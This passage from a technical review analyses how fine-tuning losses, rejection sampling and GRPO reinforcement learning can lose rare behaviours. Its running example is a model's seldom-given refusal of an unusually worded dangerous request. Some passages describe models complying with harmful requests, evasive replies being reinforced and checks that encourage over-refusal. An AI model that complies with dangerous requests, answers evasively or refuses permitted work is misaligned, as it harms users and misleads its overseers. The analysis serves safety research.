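Two later methods, Anchored SFT and PriFT, are designed to keep the gain on mathematics without the losses elsewhere. Anchored SFT adds a penalty to DFT for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Zhu and colleagues chose the direction of the divergence that grows large when the new model gives almost no probability to a token that the starting model supported, which discourages the new model from collapsing onto a few continuations.

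Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions raised its average score from 31.38 to 33.37 percent with NLL, lowered it to 29.19 with DFT, and raised it to 42.03 with Anchored SFT. Adding the same anchoring penalty to NLL gave only 30.95, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement. After training on 100,000 math examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.15 percent with NLL, 26.04 with DFT and 30.50 with Anchored SFT. Anchored SFT keeps a second model in memory, which increased memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though a variant that trains only a small set of added parameters needed about 41.

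PriFT, which uses frozen weights, has two versions. PriFT-prob weights each target token by its frozen probability. PriFT-mass adds up the frozen probabilities of the target and of every token no more likely than it. If the sum is at least 0.5, the target gets full weight; otherwise, training drops it. A word with many equally good substitutes can therefore get full weight even if its own probability is low.

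*PriFT* compares these methods on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on medicine with LLaMA-2-7B. Pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 samples.

| Method | Mathematics, average accuracy (%) | Mathematics, pass@16 (%) | Medicine, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.95 | 64.12 | 31.38 |
| NLL | 23.54 | 55.52 | 33.52 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 | 31.59 |
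| Anchored SFT | 35.90 | 60.85 | 42.40 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.65 | 68.62 | 38.11 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 | 69.60 | 42.03 |

DFT greatly improved the average answer, but the model solved fewer problems within 16 attempts than it had before training. NLL also reduced this number, so probability weighting is not the only cause. Anchored SFT reversed part of the decline, and both versions of PriFT solved more problems than the original model. Hu and colleagues also found that PriFT beat DFT on both measures. With eight attempts per problem, however, PriFT solved 59.80 percent of problems, slightly below the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 61.08 percent.

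Neither method does much to raise the probability of a correct token that starts out rare. In the running example, the first word of the unusual refusal starts with a probability of 0.01. When training begins, the new model and the starting model are identical, so the anchor has no effect and the word gets the same small gradient as under DFT. As the word's probability rises, the anchor starts to oppose the increase. In the one-token model from the previous section, with the penalty weight of 0.05 that Zhu and colleagues used, the anchor and the DFT gradient balance at a probability of about 0.95.

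PriFT-prob is even slower, because its weight stays at 0.01 however much the model improves. In the same one-token model, the refusal's first word takes about five times as long to reach a probability of 0.5 as under DFT, and about 100 times as long as under NLL. PriFT-mass never trains on the word directly if nearly all the remaining probability belongs to a single compliant opening. *PriFT* acknowledges that important tokens may start with low probability in specialized domains, and leaves tasks with weak prior support to future work. Zhu and colleagues also write that their method still relies on what the model already knows, and that they did not analyze which behaviors it might lose compared with NLL.

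*InfoSFT* (2026) argues that uniform and probability-proportional weights both fail to balance learning improbable expert tokens against preserving earlier abilities. It gives the most weight to tokens of medium probability, so it would also leave out a word that starts with a probability of 0.01.

### Where refusals would fall

Li and colleagues did not include safety among the seven domains they studied, so we can only infer where refusals fall on their continuum. Refusals of plainly harmful requests probably belong near the strong end, at least for a model that has already had safety training. In tests by Angell and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B rarely gave harmful answers when it chose the most probable token at each step. In an unusual context, the right response may be far less probable, which would put it near the weak end even for the same model and type of behavior.

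*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that wording matters this much. It measured the probability of one fixed refusal, "I can't fulfill that request.", after 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The typical probability per token was about 3 percent for the original prompts and 30 percent for the rewritten ones, which compounds to a factor of about ten million over the sentence's seven tokens. These numbers show that a refusal's probability can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, but they do not show where dangerous requests fall on the continuum, because the aligned model did not visibly refuse any of the rewritten prompts and other refusals might behave differently.

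The diagnostic Li and colleagues recommend could miss this problem. They suggest measuring the probabilities a model gives to examples of the task and considering the weighted loss when the task is well represented in pretraining. The 30-token refusal from the previous section, with its first token at 0.01 and the rest at 0.9, averages 0.87, which is higher than the average for the math data. The diagnostic would therefore favor the weighted loss even though the model almost never starts this refusal. Li and colleagues caution that predicted probability is an imperfect measure of capability, particularly when a model is confidently wrong.

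If the refusals in the training data are correct, the closer comparison is the experiment with clean labels, where NLL did better. If many of them are annotators' mistakes, the weighted loss could do better.

Palmyra x6, a model trained with one of these losses, has been tested for safety. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer built it by using Anchored SFT to teach tool use to GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters. Du and colleagues then ran FORTRESS, a benchmark of 500 adversarial requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Without a system message, Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 for safety on the adversarial requests, and GLM-5.2 scored 58.4. For helpfulness on the harmless requests, Palmyra x6 scored 97.4 and GLM-5.2 scored 97.2. Du and colleagues call the results nearly identical.

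The test measures whether the model kept its existing refusals, and the results suggest that it kept most of them. This doesn't show that the loss preserved them, because the researchers did not run FORTRESS on a version trained with NLL, and a single pass over a small dataset at a very low learning rate might have preserved them anyway. The training was also unlikely to teach new refusals, because the judge that selected the training examples scored every refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and the pipeline discarded them.

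## Does training on a model's own accepted answers lose rare cases?

The pipeline behind Palmyra x6 trained only on examples that a judge had accepted. This selection can neglect rare behavior even when the loss is plain NLL, because the model can learn from a rare answer only if it appears among the samples. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes fine-tuning on accepted samples as widely used, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

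### From samples to training data

In each round of rejection sampling, the developers sample answers to a fixed set of prompts, check them, fine-tune the model on the ones that pass, and sample from the new model in the next round. In mathematics, the check usually compares the final result with a known solution. Some versions keep every accepted answer, while the version Patel describes keeps only the best answer to each prompt.

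Let A(x, y) be 1 if the check accepts answer y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The pass rate P(x) is the total probability of all acceptable answers. The accepted answers then follow the distribution

q(y | x) = π(y | x) × A(x, y) / P(x).

The accepted answers follow the model's own distribution, with the unacceptable answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. An acceptable answer's weight in the training data is therefore proportional to its probability under the model. If a prompt has two acceptable answers, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.005, the first appears 100 times as often as the second.

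NLL is lowest when the model matches its training distribution. With unlimited samples, a flawless check and an exact fit, one round would raise every nonzero pass rate to 1 and leave the 100-to-1 ratio unchanged. A second round would change nothing, because the check would reject nothing. Repeated probability weighting, by contrast, keeps shifting probability toward the majority answer. In rejection sampling, rare cases disappear because the number of samples is finite, and they lose influence when developers pool answers from different prompts.

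### Sixty-four tries at each prompt

With 64 samples per prompt, the number of accepted answers averages 64P, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − P)⁶⁴.

| Pass rate | Average number of accepted answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | practically certain |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 6.2% |

If the developers pool all accepted answers, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 contributes, on average, 500 times as many examples as one with a pass rate of 0.001. If they keep one answer per prompt, the ratio falls to about 16. They would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of getting an accepted answer to the harder prompt.

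Pooling accepted answers across prompts weights each prompt by the model's likelihood of answering it acceptably. A prompt's average first gradient is the mean of A × ∇ log π, which equals ∇P, where P is the pass rate. If a single logit controls whether the answer is acceptable, this gradient has size P(1 − P), the same formula as for the probability-weighted loss but with the pass rate in place of the token's probability. Sampling each prompt until it yielded the same number of accepted answers would cancel the factor P, so training would follow the gradient of log P.

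DFT neglects a rare refusal by shrinking the update from every copy of it, whereas rejection sampling keeps the update at full size but is unlikely to produce a refusal to learn from. Suppose the training set has 1,000 similar prompts, each with a pass rate of 0.001. Drawing 64 samples per prompt would produce accepted answers for about 62 prompts, and the model might generalize from those to the rest. A prompt with the same pass rate but no similar prompts in the training set would usually contribute nothing.

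Further rounds give unsolved prompts more chances, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the share that remains unsolved. If each unsolved prompt has a pass rate of at least p in a given round and gets K samples, that round multiplies the expected share of unsolved prompts by at most (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.001 and K = 64, ten rounds would leave at most 53 percent of them unsolved in expectation.

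That result depends on the pass rate staying at 0.001. If training on easier prompts halved the rate every round, only about 12 percent of these prompts would ever get an answer, however many rounds were run. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that pass rates decay under methods that fine-tune only on good answers, but its theorem assumes the rates rather than deriving them.

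### Self-training without a check

If the developers skip the check, every sampled answer enters the training data. The average first gradient is then zero:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to one. On average, the first step therefore neither strengthens nor weakens rare behavior. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) puts it, exact self-imitation has no improvement direction.

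However, a finite sample rarely matches the model's distribution exactly. A behavior with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 samples about 37 percent of the time. A model that exactly copied the frequencies in such a sample would never produce the behavior again, even after later rounds of training on its own answers. In other runs, the behavior appears two or three times and becomes more common. Its average probability across runs stays at 0.001, but the runs where it became more common can still lose it in a later round.

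In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting degradation over generations "model collapse". They showed that when each generation copies its frequencies from a finite sample of the previous one, every run eventually ends with only one item left. An item's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency, so an item that starts at 0.001 dies out in 999 of 1,000 runs.

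They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained nine further generations, each on text generated by the one before. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, started at 34 on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw no original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance degraded only slightly, though these runs also made twice as many passes over the data.

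In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, later generations of the model produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some text that the original would never have produced. Self-training can therefore lose rare good outputs while adding rare bad ones. Part of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, instead of plain random sampling.

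How quickly an item disappears depends on how often it occurred at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that an item with c occurrences in the original dataset survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k). The time it takes to forget an item is therefore roughly proportional to c. They also derived a sharper formula, 1 − exp(−c gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). It is exact if the size of each dataset varies randomly in a particular way, and gives these survival probabilities:

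| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically certain | practically certain | 86% |

A few rounds of unfiltered self-training therefore mainly endanger items that occur only a handful of times. Suresh and colleagues emphasize how slowly everything else is lost. An overall measure of diversity can miss the loss of the rarest items. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* calculates that each round with N samples removes, on average, a fraction 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples, a round removes only 0.1% of that diversity but more than a third of the items with a frequency of 0.001.

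Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. When each round starts from a pretrained model, a behavior missing from the new data can keep some of its probability, and related examples may help preserve it. Imperfect fitting can also worsen the loss of rare cases, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. The survival probabilities in the table are therefore a guide to which items are most at risk, not a forecast for a chat assistant.

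### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the error on held-out stories grew. When they added the output to the existing data, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the error still grew, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with an equally large set of purely generated text.

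Rare details can disappear even when average error stays low. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that performance on rare items deteriorates early. According to *Position* (2026), languages with little training text may be especially vulnerable because they are already in the low-probability part of the data.

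Later theory gives conditions under which original data prevents collapse. *Model non-collapse* (2025) shows that for distributions over separate items, such as words, a steady chance of drawing real samples in each batch is enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks toward zero, if there are enough samples and some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also shows that collapse can be arbitrarily fast without those assumptions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact minimum ratio of human to generated data as an open question.

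For the assistant in the running example, keeping the original data would mean including the same human-written refusals in every round. Those examples could not drop out by chance, although their share of the data would shrink as generated answers accumulated. This helps the assistant retain refusals that are in the original data, but it can't supply missing ones.

### Hard questions in mathematics and programming

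When only answers that pass a check are kept, hard prompts are at a disadvantage in every round, not just when sampling is unlucky. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in MetaMathQA, a public dataset of accepted answers to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The hardest level was the largest group in the original training set, but sampling produced no correct answer to 51.1 percent of its problems, and the level supplied only 10.5 percent of the accepted answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5 rather than the models later trained on them, but whichever model generates the answers, the problems it solves less often yield fewer accepted answers from the same number of samples.

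The bias was weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, because most of those questions have high pass rates. The missing MATH problems may still have been solvable. When given over 100 tries at each problem in a sample from the MATH test set, a math-trained model with 7 billion parameters solved more than 90 percent of them at least once. But adding one accepted answer for every problem that lacked one did little to improve accuracy on MATH, and Tong and colleagues conclude that complex problems generally need more examples. Keeping one answer per prompt narrows the gap from a factor of 500 to a factor of 16, but it may still leave the hard prompts with too little training.

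Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied the same imbalance in models that trained on their own answers. They trained four base models over four rounds, first on human-written solutions and then on the model's own correct answers, drawn from eight samples per question. The self-generated data contained a smaller share of difficult problems than the original data. Its solutions were generally shorter, with lengths peaking at around 200 tokens, and more predictable, as measured by their lower perplexity under Llama3-8B. Ding and colleagues call this "tail narrowing".

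They also argue that the imbalance grows from round to round. The comparisons of difficulty, length and perplexity are weaker evidence for this, because they set self-generated data against the original data and not one round against the next. The effect on accuracy was mixed as well:

| Base model | Questions with a correct sample (%) | GSM8K accuracy: human data → own answers (%) | MATH accuracy: human data → own answers (%) |
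|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 31.31 → 33.13 | 4.52 → 5.86 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6 | 57.47 → 59.14 | 14.96 → 11.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8 | 60.73 → 68.92 | 28.66 → 31.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 44.96 → 40.56 | 8.74 → 7.14 |

Only Llama3-8B improved on the easier test and got worse on the harder one, which is the pattern we would expect if training neglected hard questions. Two models improved on both tests even though they left many questions unsolved, and Mistral-7B got worse on both. When Ding and colleagues added a human-written solution for every question without a correct sample, all four models performed better. This suggests that the missing questions mattered, but the human solutions may also have helped by showing reasoning that the models could not produce themselves.

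In newer experiments, Gurung and colleagues selected programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 tries and trained the model on its correct answers to them. On similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, the share it solved within eight tries rose from 0.9 percent to 1.1 percent when the training data came from four samples per problem, and to 1.8 percent when it came from 64. Training on samples that took deliberately different approaches worked much better, even when the researchers kept only incorrect answers. The shortage of correct answers was therefore only part of the problem, because ordinary samples also tend to repeat the model's usual approach.

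Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained the same kind of model to write short text-editing programs from examples, with an exact automatic check. On the easier of two test sets, the share of tasks solved within eight tries rose from about 47 percent, by 6.4 points in the first round of self-training and 2.3 points in the second. With 64 tries, however, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. Strozzi considers four runs indicative but not conclusive. Self-training had made many solutions easier to find, but the trained model no longer found some that the starting model had found only rarely.

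The bias toward easy questions remains a practical concern. To counter it, *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives unsolved problems up to 100 further attempts, and Ding and colleagues use hints.

### What would have to hold for refusals

These results come from mathematics and programming, where a reference answer or a test determines whether an answer is correct. Whether they carry over to refusals depends first on how the check scores a refusal. Ding and colleagues accept an answer if its final result matches the reference. A refusal has no final result, so a check like this would reject it. If the training set accidentally included a dangerous prompt, refusing would be correct but would get zero weight, however often the model refused.

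Safety checks also make mistakes, and those mistakes compound over rounds. Suppose the check accepts a share a of refusals and a share b of compliant answers. With many samples and an exact fit, each round multiplies the odds of refusing by a/b. The assistant in the running example starts with a 1 percent chance of refusing the unusual wording. If the check accepts 90 percent of refusals and mistakenly accepts 5 percent of compliant answers, that chance rises to 15 percent after one round, 77 percent after two and 98 percent after three. A check that rewards helpfulness, accepting 5 percent of refusals and 90 percent of compliant answers, would lower the chance from 1 percent to 0.06 percent in one round.

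The same reversed check would also weaken the model's existing refusals. If a plainly worded dangerous request were in the training set, the model's refusal rate on it would fall from 99 percent to 85 percent after one round and 23 percent after two. A check that accepted refusals to every request would instead encourage over-refusal. The check's scores may not reveal such errors. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that acceptance scores can rise while correctness by an outside standard falls.

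Even with an accurate check, the developers must be able to sample the refusal, and common sampling settings make this harder. Ding and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. If a refusal opening has probability 0.01 and a compliant one has 0.99, this temperature lowers the refusal's probability to about 0.0014. The chance of seeing it in 64 samples falls from 47 to 9 percent. Tong and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the same example, the compliant opening would fill that set by itself, so the refusal would never be sampled unless a higher temperature first flattened the probabilities.

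The low pass rates that cause trouble in mathematics should be uncommon for plainly worded dangerous requests, because a safety-trained model nearly always refuses them. Unusually worded dangerous requests resemble hard mathematics problems, but only if they appear among the prompts. Mathematics researchers start from a fixed list of problems and can count the ones without an accepted answer, but safety developers may not know which unusual wordings are missing from their list.

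Refusals may also need fewer examples than hard mathematics. A difficult problem can require a long chain of reasoning that the model seldom completes, whereas a safety-trained model can already write refusals and only has to detect when one is needed. Tong and colleagues found that ensuring at least one accepted answer for each easy question raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points when the dataset was small. A few accepted examples could be enough if refusals are like easy questions in this respect, but refusals may be more like MATH problems when the danger is hard to recognize.

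Rejection sampling does even less to prevent the one-in-a-million failure. A set of 100,000 sampled answers has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such failure. In that case, the model trains on the same data whether the check would catch every such failure or none.

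## Does reinforcement learning strengthen only what the model already does?

Reinforcement learning, like rejection sampling, depends on answers that the model itself produces. But it keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, and it also learns from failed answers. An assistant that complies with an unusual dangerous request 99 times in 100 could in principle learn from all 99 mistakes. With the most common algorithm, however, it learns from a mistake only when the group of answers sampled for the same request includes a better one.

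### One group of answers, step by step

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it takes four steps:

1. The model samples a group of N answers.
2. A checker or reward model gives each answer a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ.
4. The update follows the average of Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), so answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less.

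This is the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward. Subtracting an average doesn't change the update's expected direction, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, but it does reduce the noise. Groups typically hold 4 to 16 rollouts (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *CoRPO*).

Suppose one of eight answers to the unusual request is a refusal, which scores 1, and the other seven comply and score 0. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the refusal has an advantage of 2.65 and each compliant answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four of the eight answers were refusals, each refusal would have an advantage of 1 and each compliant answer −1. A successful answer therefore gets more credit when fewer others in its group succeed.

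If all eight sampled answers comply, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update except any penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. An unsampled answer has no term in the update. Its probability can still change, but only because other answers gain or lose probability or because it shares parameters with them.

When a refusal has a probability of 0.01, most groups of eight responses contain no refusals. If the probability is 0.001, only about one group in 125 contains a refusal.

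Graded scores can provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, but the signal is not always useful. Garg and colleagues point out that the least bad answer in such a group still scores above the average and gets a positive advantage. Suppose all eight answers comply with a harmful request, and a judge gives seven of them 0 and a slightly vaguer one 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference, so the vaguer harmful answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the lone refusal got.

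### Prompts with high and low pass rates

Each algorithm that Davis and Recht analyze does gradient ascent, on average, on some increasing function of the pass rate p. Its average update is therefore w(p) × ∇p, where the weight w is the slope of that function. For plain expected reward, the function is p itself, so w = 1. For GRPO, the function is roughly 2 arcsin(√p), with w = 1/√(p(1−p)) when groups are very large. For rejection sampling that averages over each prompt's accepted answers, it is roughly log p, with w = 1/p.

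| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |

GRPO gives hard prompts a weight between those given by the other two objectives. Its weight rises again on prompts the model nearly always gets right, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conjectures that this rise contributes to sharpening when a dataset contains many easy prompts.

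These weights multiply ∇p, which is small when p is small. In the one-logit model, training on expected reward is therefore as slow as training on the probability-weighted loss, and training on log-likelihood is as fast as training on NLL. GRPO falls in between. Raising the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 20 units of time with GRPO, 108 with expected reward and 5.6 with log-likelihood. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 63 units with GRPO, 1,013 with expected reward and 8 with log-likelihood.

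Training on expected reward can make little progress when a model rarely succeeds at first. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a classifier on ImageNet, where the network must pick the right label out of 1,000 and so starts with a tiny pass rate. The classifier improved steadily with ordinary likelihood training but hardly at all with training on expected reward, even with very many samples per image.

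Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer one weighting over another, since a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum, a pass rate of 1, under all of them. The weighting does affect how fast the model learns, and it affects the outcome when prompts compete for the same parameters.

The table also assumes very large groups. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that, with groups of size N, GRPO's weight can't exceed about √(N − 1) as the pass rate approaches zero. For a group of eight, this ceiling is 2.6, while the weight at a pass rate of 0.5 is 1.9. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 therefore gets about 1.4 times the weight of one at 0.5, instead of the 16 times given by the large-group formula. Learning the rarer behavior in the one-logit model then takes about 390 units instead of 63. Rejection sampling with eight tries also has a ceiling, which is 8.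 Both ceilings exist because, at low pass rates, most small groups contain no success to amplify.

### Likely and unlikely answers to the same prompt

The weight w(p) applies to a whole prompt and does not determine how credit is divided among that prompt's acceptable answers. Every objective in the table gives more of that credit to the more likely answers.

In the earlier example, a prompt has two acceptable answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.005. Suppose one unacceptable answer has the remaining 0.495 and each answer has its own logit. The average update raises an acceptable answer's logit in proportion to w(p) × π(y) × (1 − p), so the common answer's logit rises 100 times as fast as the rare one's. By the time the pass rate has grown from 0.505 to 0.99, the rare answer's probability has fallen from 0.005 to about 0.001. It falls because the probabilities must sum to one, and the common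 answer's logit has risen a lot while the rare answer's has barely moved.

Changing w(p) doesn't help the rare answer, because it multiplies all three logit updates by the same number. Expected reward, GRPO and log-likelihood therefore follow the same path at different speeds. A method can give hard prompts more weight and still displace the less likely acceptable answers to each one. In the previous section's idealized round of rejection sampling, an exact fit to unlimited accepted answers kept the ratio at 100 to 1. Here, small gradient steps increase it to about 1,000 to 1.

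The calculation uses average updates, as if the groups were unlimited. Sampling adds another way to lose rare answers, which Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, call a tail miss. Let μ be the pass rate and τ the probability of some rare subset of the acceptable answers. A tail miss occurs when the group contains both right and wrong answers, so that the model learns something, but none from the rare subset. Its probability is

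(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that no rollout falls in the rare subset. The other two remove the groups that teach nothing, because all their answers are right or all are wrong. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01:

| Group size | Chance of a tail miss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

When reinforcement learning compares sampled answers within a group, the commonly used group sizes between 2 and 256 are the worst for preserving rare answers. Groups of two often have no difference in reward, so they don't change the model, and groups of 256 usually include the rare answer.

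In the running example, refusing is the only acceptable answer to the unusual request, so μ equals τ and the formula gives zero. The assistant learns nothing from a group without refusals, so it can't learn the wrong lesson from one. But suppose the checker accepts both a clear refusal, which the assistant gives 1 percent of the time, and a vague, evasive reply, which it gives nearly half the time. Then 92 percent of groups of eight reinforce evasion and contain no refusal.

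### Evidence that rare correct answers lose out

Plyusov and colleagues simulated this effect in a policy where every probability is visible. The policy chooses among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct actions rose at every group size. They also measured what share of the initial probability on correct actions belonged to actions whose probability had not fallen. This share stayed high for small and very large groups but collapsed at intermediate sizes, as training concentrated on a few correct actions. They caution that the boundaries of this intermediate range depend on the starting distribution and don't carry over to language models.

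They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes. The last column of the table shows how much the NLL rose for a fixed set of correct solutions that had low probability under the original model.

| Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Rise in NLL of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
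| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

In every run, training more than tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first try. With 256 tries, the model trained in groups of eight solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the one trained in groups of two solved more. Training therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not always. Rare solutions became less likely in every run, even the one that solved more problems with 256 tries.

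Pass@256 also fell on tasks outside the training data. On tests of instruction following, logic and science, it dropped from 70.7 to 55.9 percent after training in groups of eight, even though pass@1 rose. An existing behavior can therefore become rarer when a model trains on something unrelated, although these tests did not include refusals.

Pass@k at large k matters here because it is sensitive to rare answers. If training raises the probability of a solution from 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512, the change in pass@1 is too small to notice, but pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 percent.

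He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, examined which correct answers GRPO strengthens. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no lucky guess could count as correct. The model attempted each of 9,600 theorems 32 times. Training improved pass@1 through pass@16, but the original model did better when given hundreds of attempts. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability before training and measured how often training had made the correct ones more probable. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely.

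These rare proofs had been sampled and rewarded, so absence from the group can't explain why training neglected them. He et al. note that GRPO's objective doesn't itself favor likely answers once they are in the sample, and they suspect the optimizer causes the bias. Shared parameters are another plausible cause. If most correct proofs in a group have a similar style, their updates reinforce one another, and the update from a proof in an unusual style competes with all of them. An oddly worded refusal among many ordinary ones could be neglected for the same reason.

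### Clipping and improbable tokens

Training systems often reuse one batch of rollouts for several updates. From the second update on, each token is weighted by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. GRPO clips this ratio, usually at 0.8 and 1.2, to keep the model from changing too much based on old data. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable, it stops contributing to the gradient until the next batch.

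*DAPO* (2025), which describes a ByteDance training system, points out that this limit affects tokens unevenly. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it, but a token with probability 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The first word of the unusual refusal starts with a probability of 0.01. After it reaches 0.012, the seven compliant answers in its group still lower the probability of the compliant opening, which indirectly raises the probability of the refusal. But lowering a token with a probability of 0.99 produces a logit gradient of only about 0.01 per sample, so the seven together supply about 1 percent of the upward push that the refusal had before reaching 0.012.

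The limit resets with each new batch of samples. A token whose probability rose 20 percent with each batch would still need 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, and the refusal would have to appear in every one. The limit has no effect if the system makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

*DAPO* used 16 updates per batch and raised the upper limit to 1.28, which lets a probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 36 to 38 percent. *DAPO* also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and replaces them with groups from other prompts. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) observes that it steers training toward prompts of medium difficulty. With *DAPO*'s 16 rollouts per prompt, a request that the assistant refuses 1 percent of the time would drop out of the batch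 85 percent of the time.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) takes a looser approach. It found that words such as "Wait" and "However", which often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning, were improbable at first and stopped contributing to the gradient after the first update. Its algorithm, CISPO, caps the importance weight but never removes a token from the gradient. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many training steps.

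Both fixes still rely on the ratio, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100 but moves less than 1 percent of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percent, yet stays within the usual limits on the ratio. Qi and colleagues therefore cut a gradient according to how much probability has moved, which gives rare tokens far more room to change. *BandPO* (2026) keeps limits on the ratio but makes them depend on the token's probability.

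Clipping can also help rare answers, depending on which answers reach the limit first. When He and colleagues went over each batch of proofs two or three times, the likely proofs reached the limit early, so later updates came from the unlikely ones. The original model solved 7,707 training theorems, compared with 7,860 after training with one pass per batch and 8,008 with two. The runs with more passes also had a stronger penalty for drifting, but they found that this penalty alone brought little improvement.

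### Does training add anything new?

A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so an answer can be called "new" only relative to some number of tries. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a pass rate of 0.3 percent.

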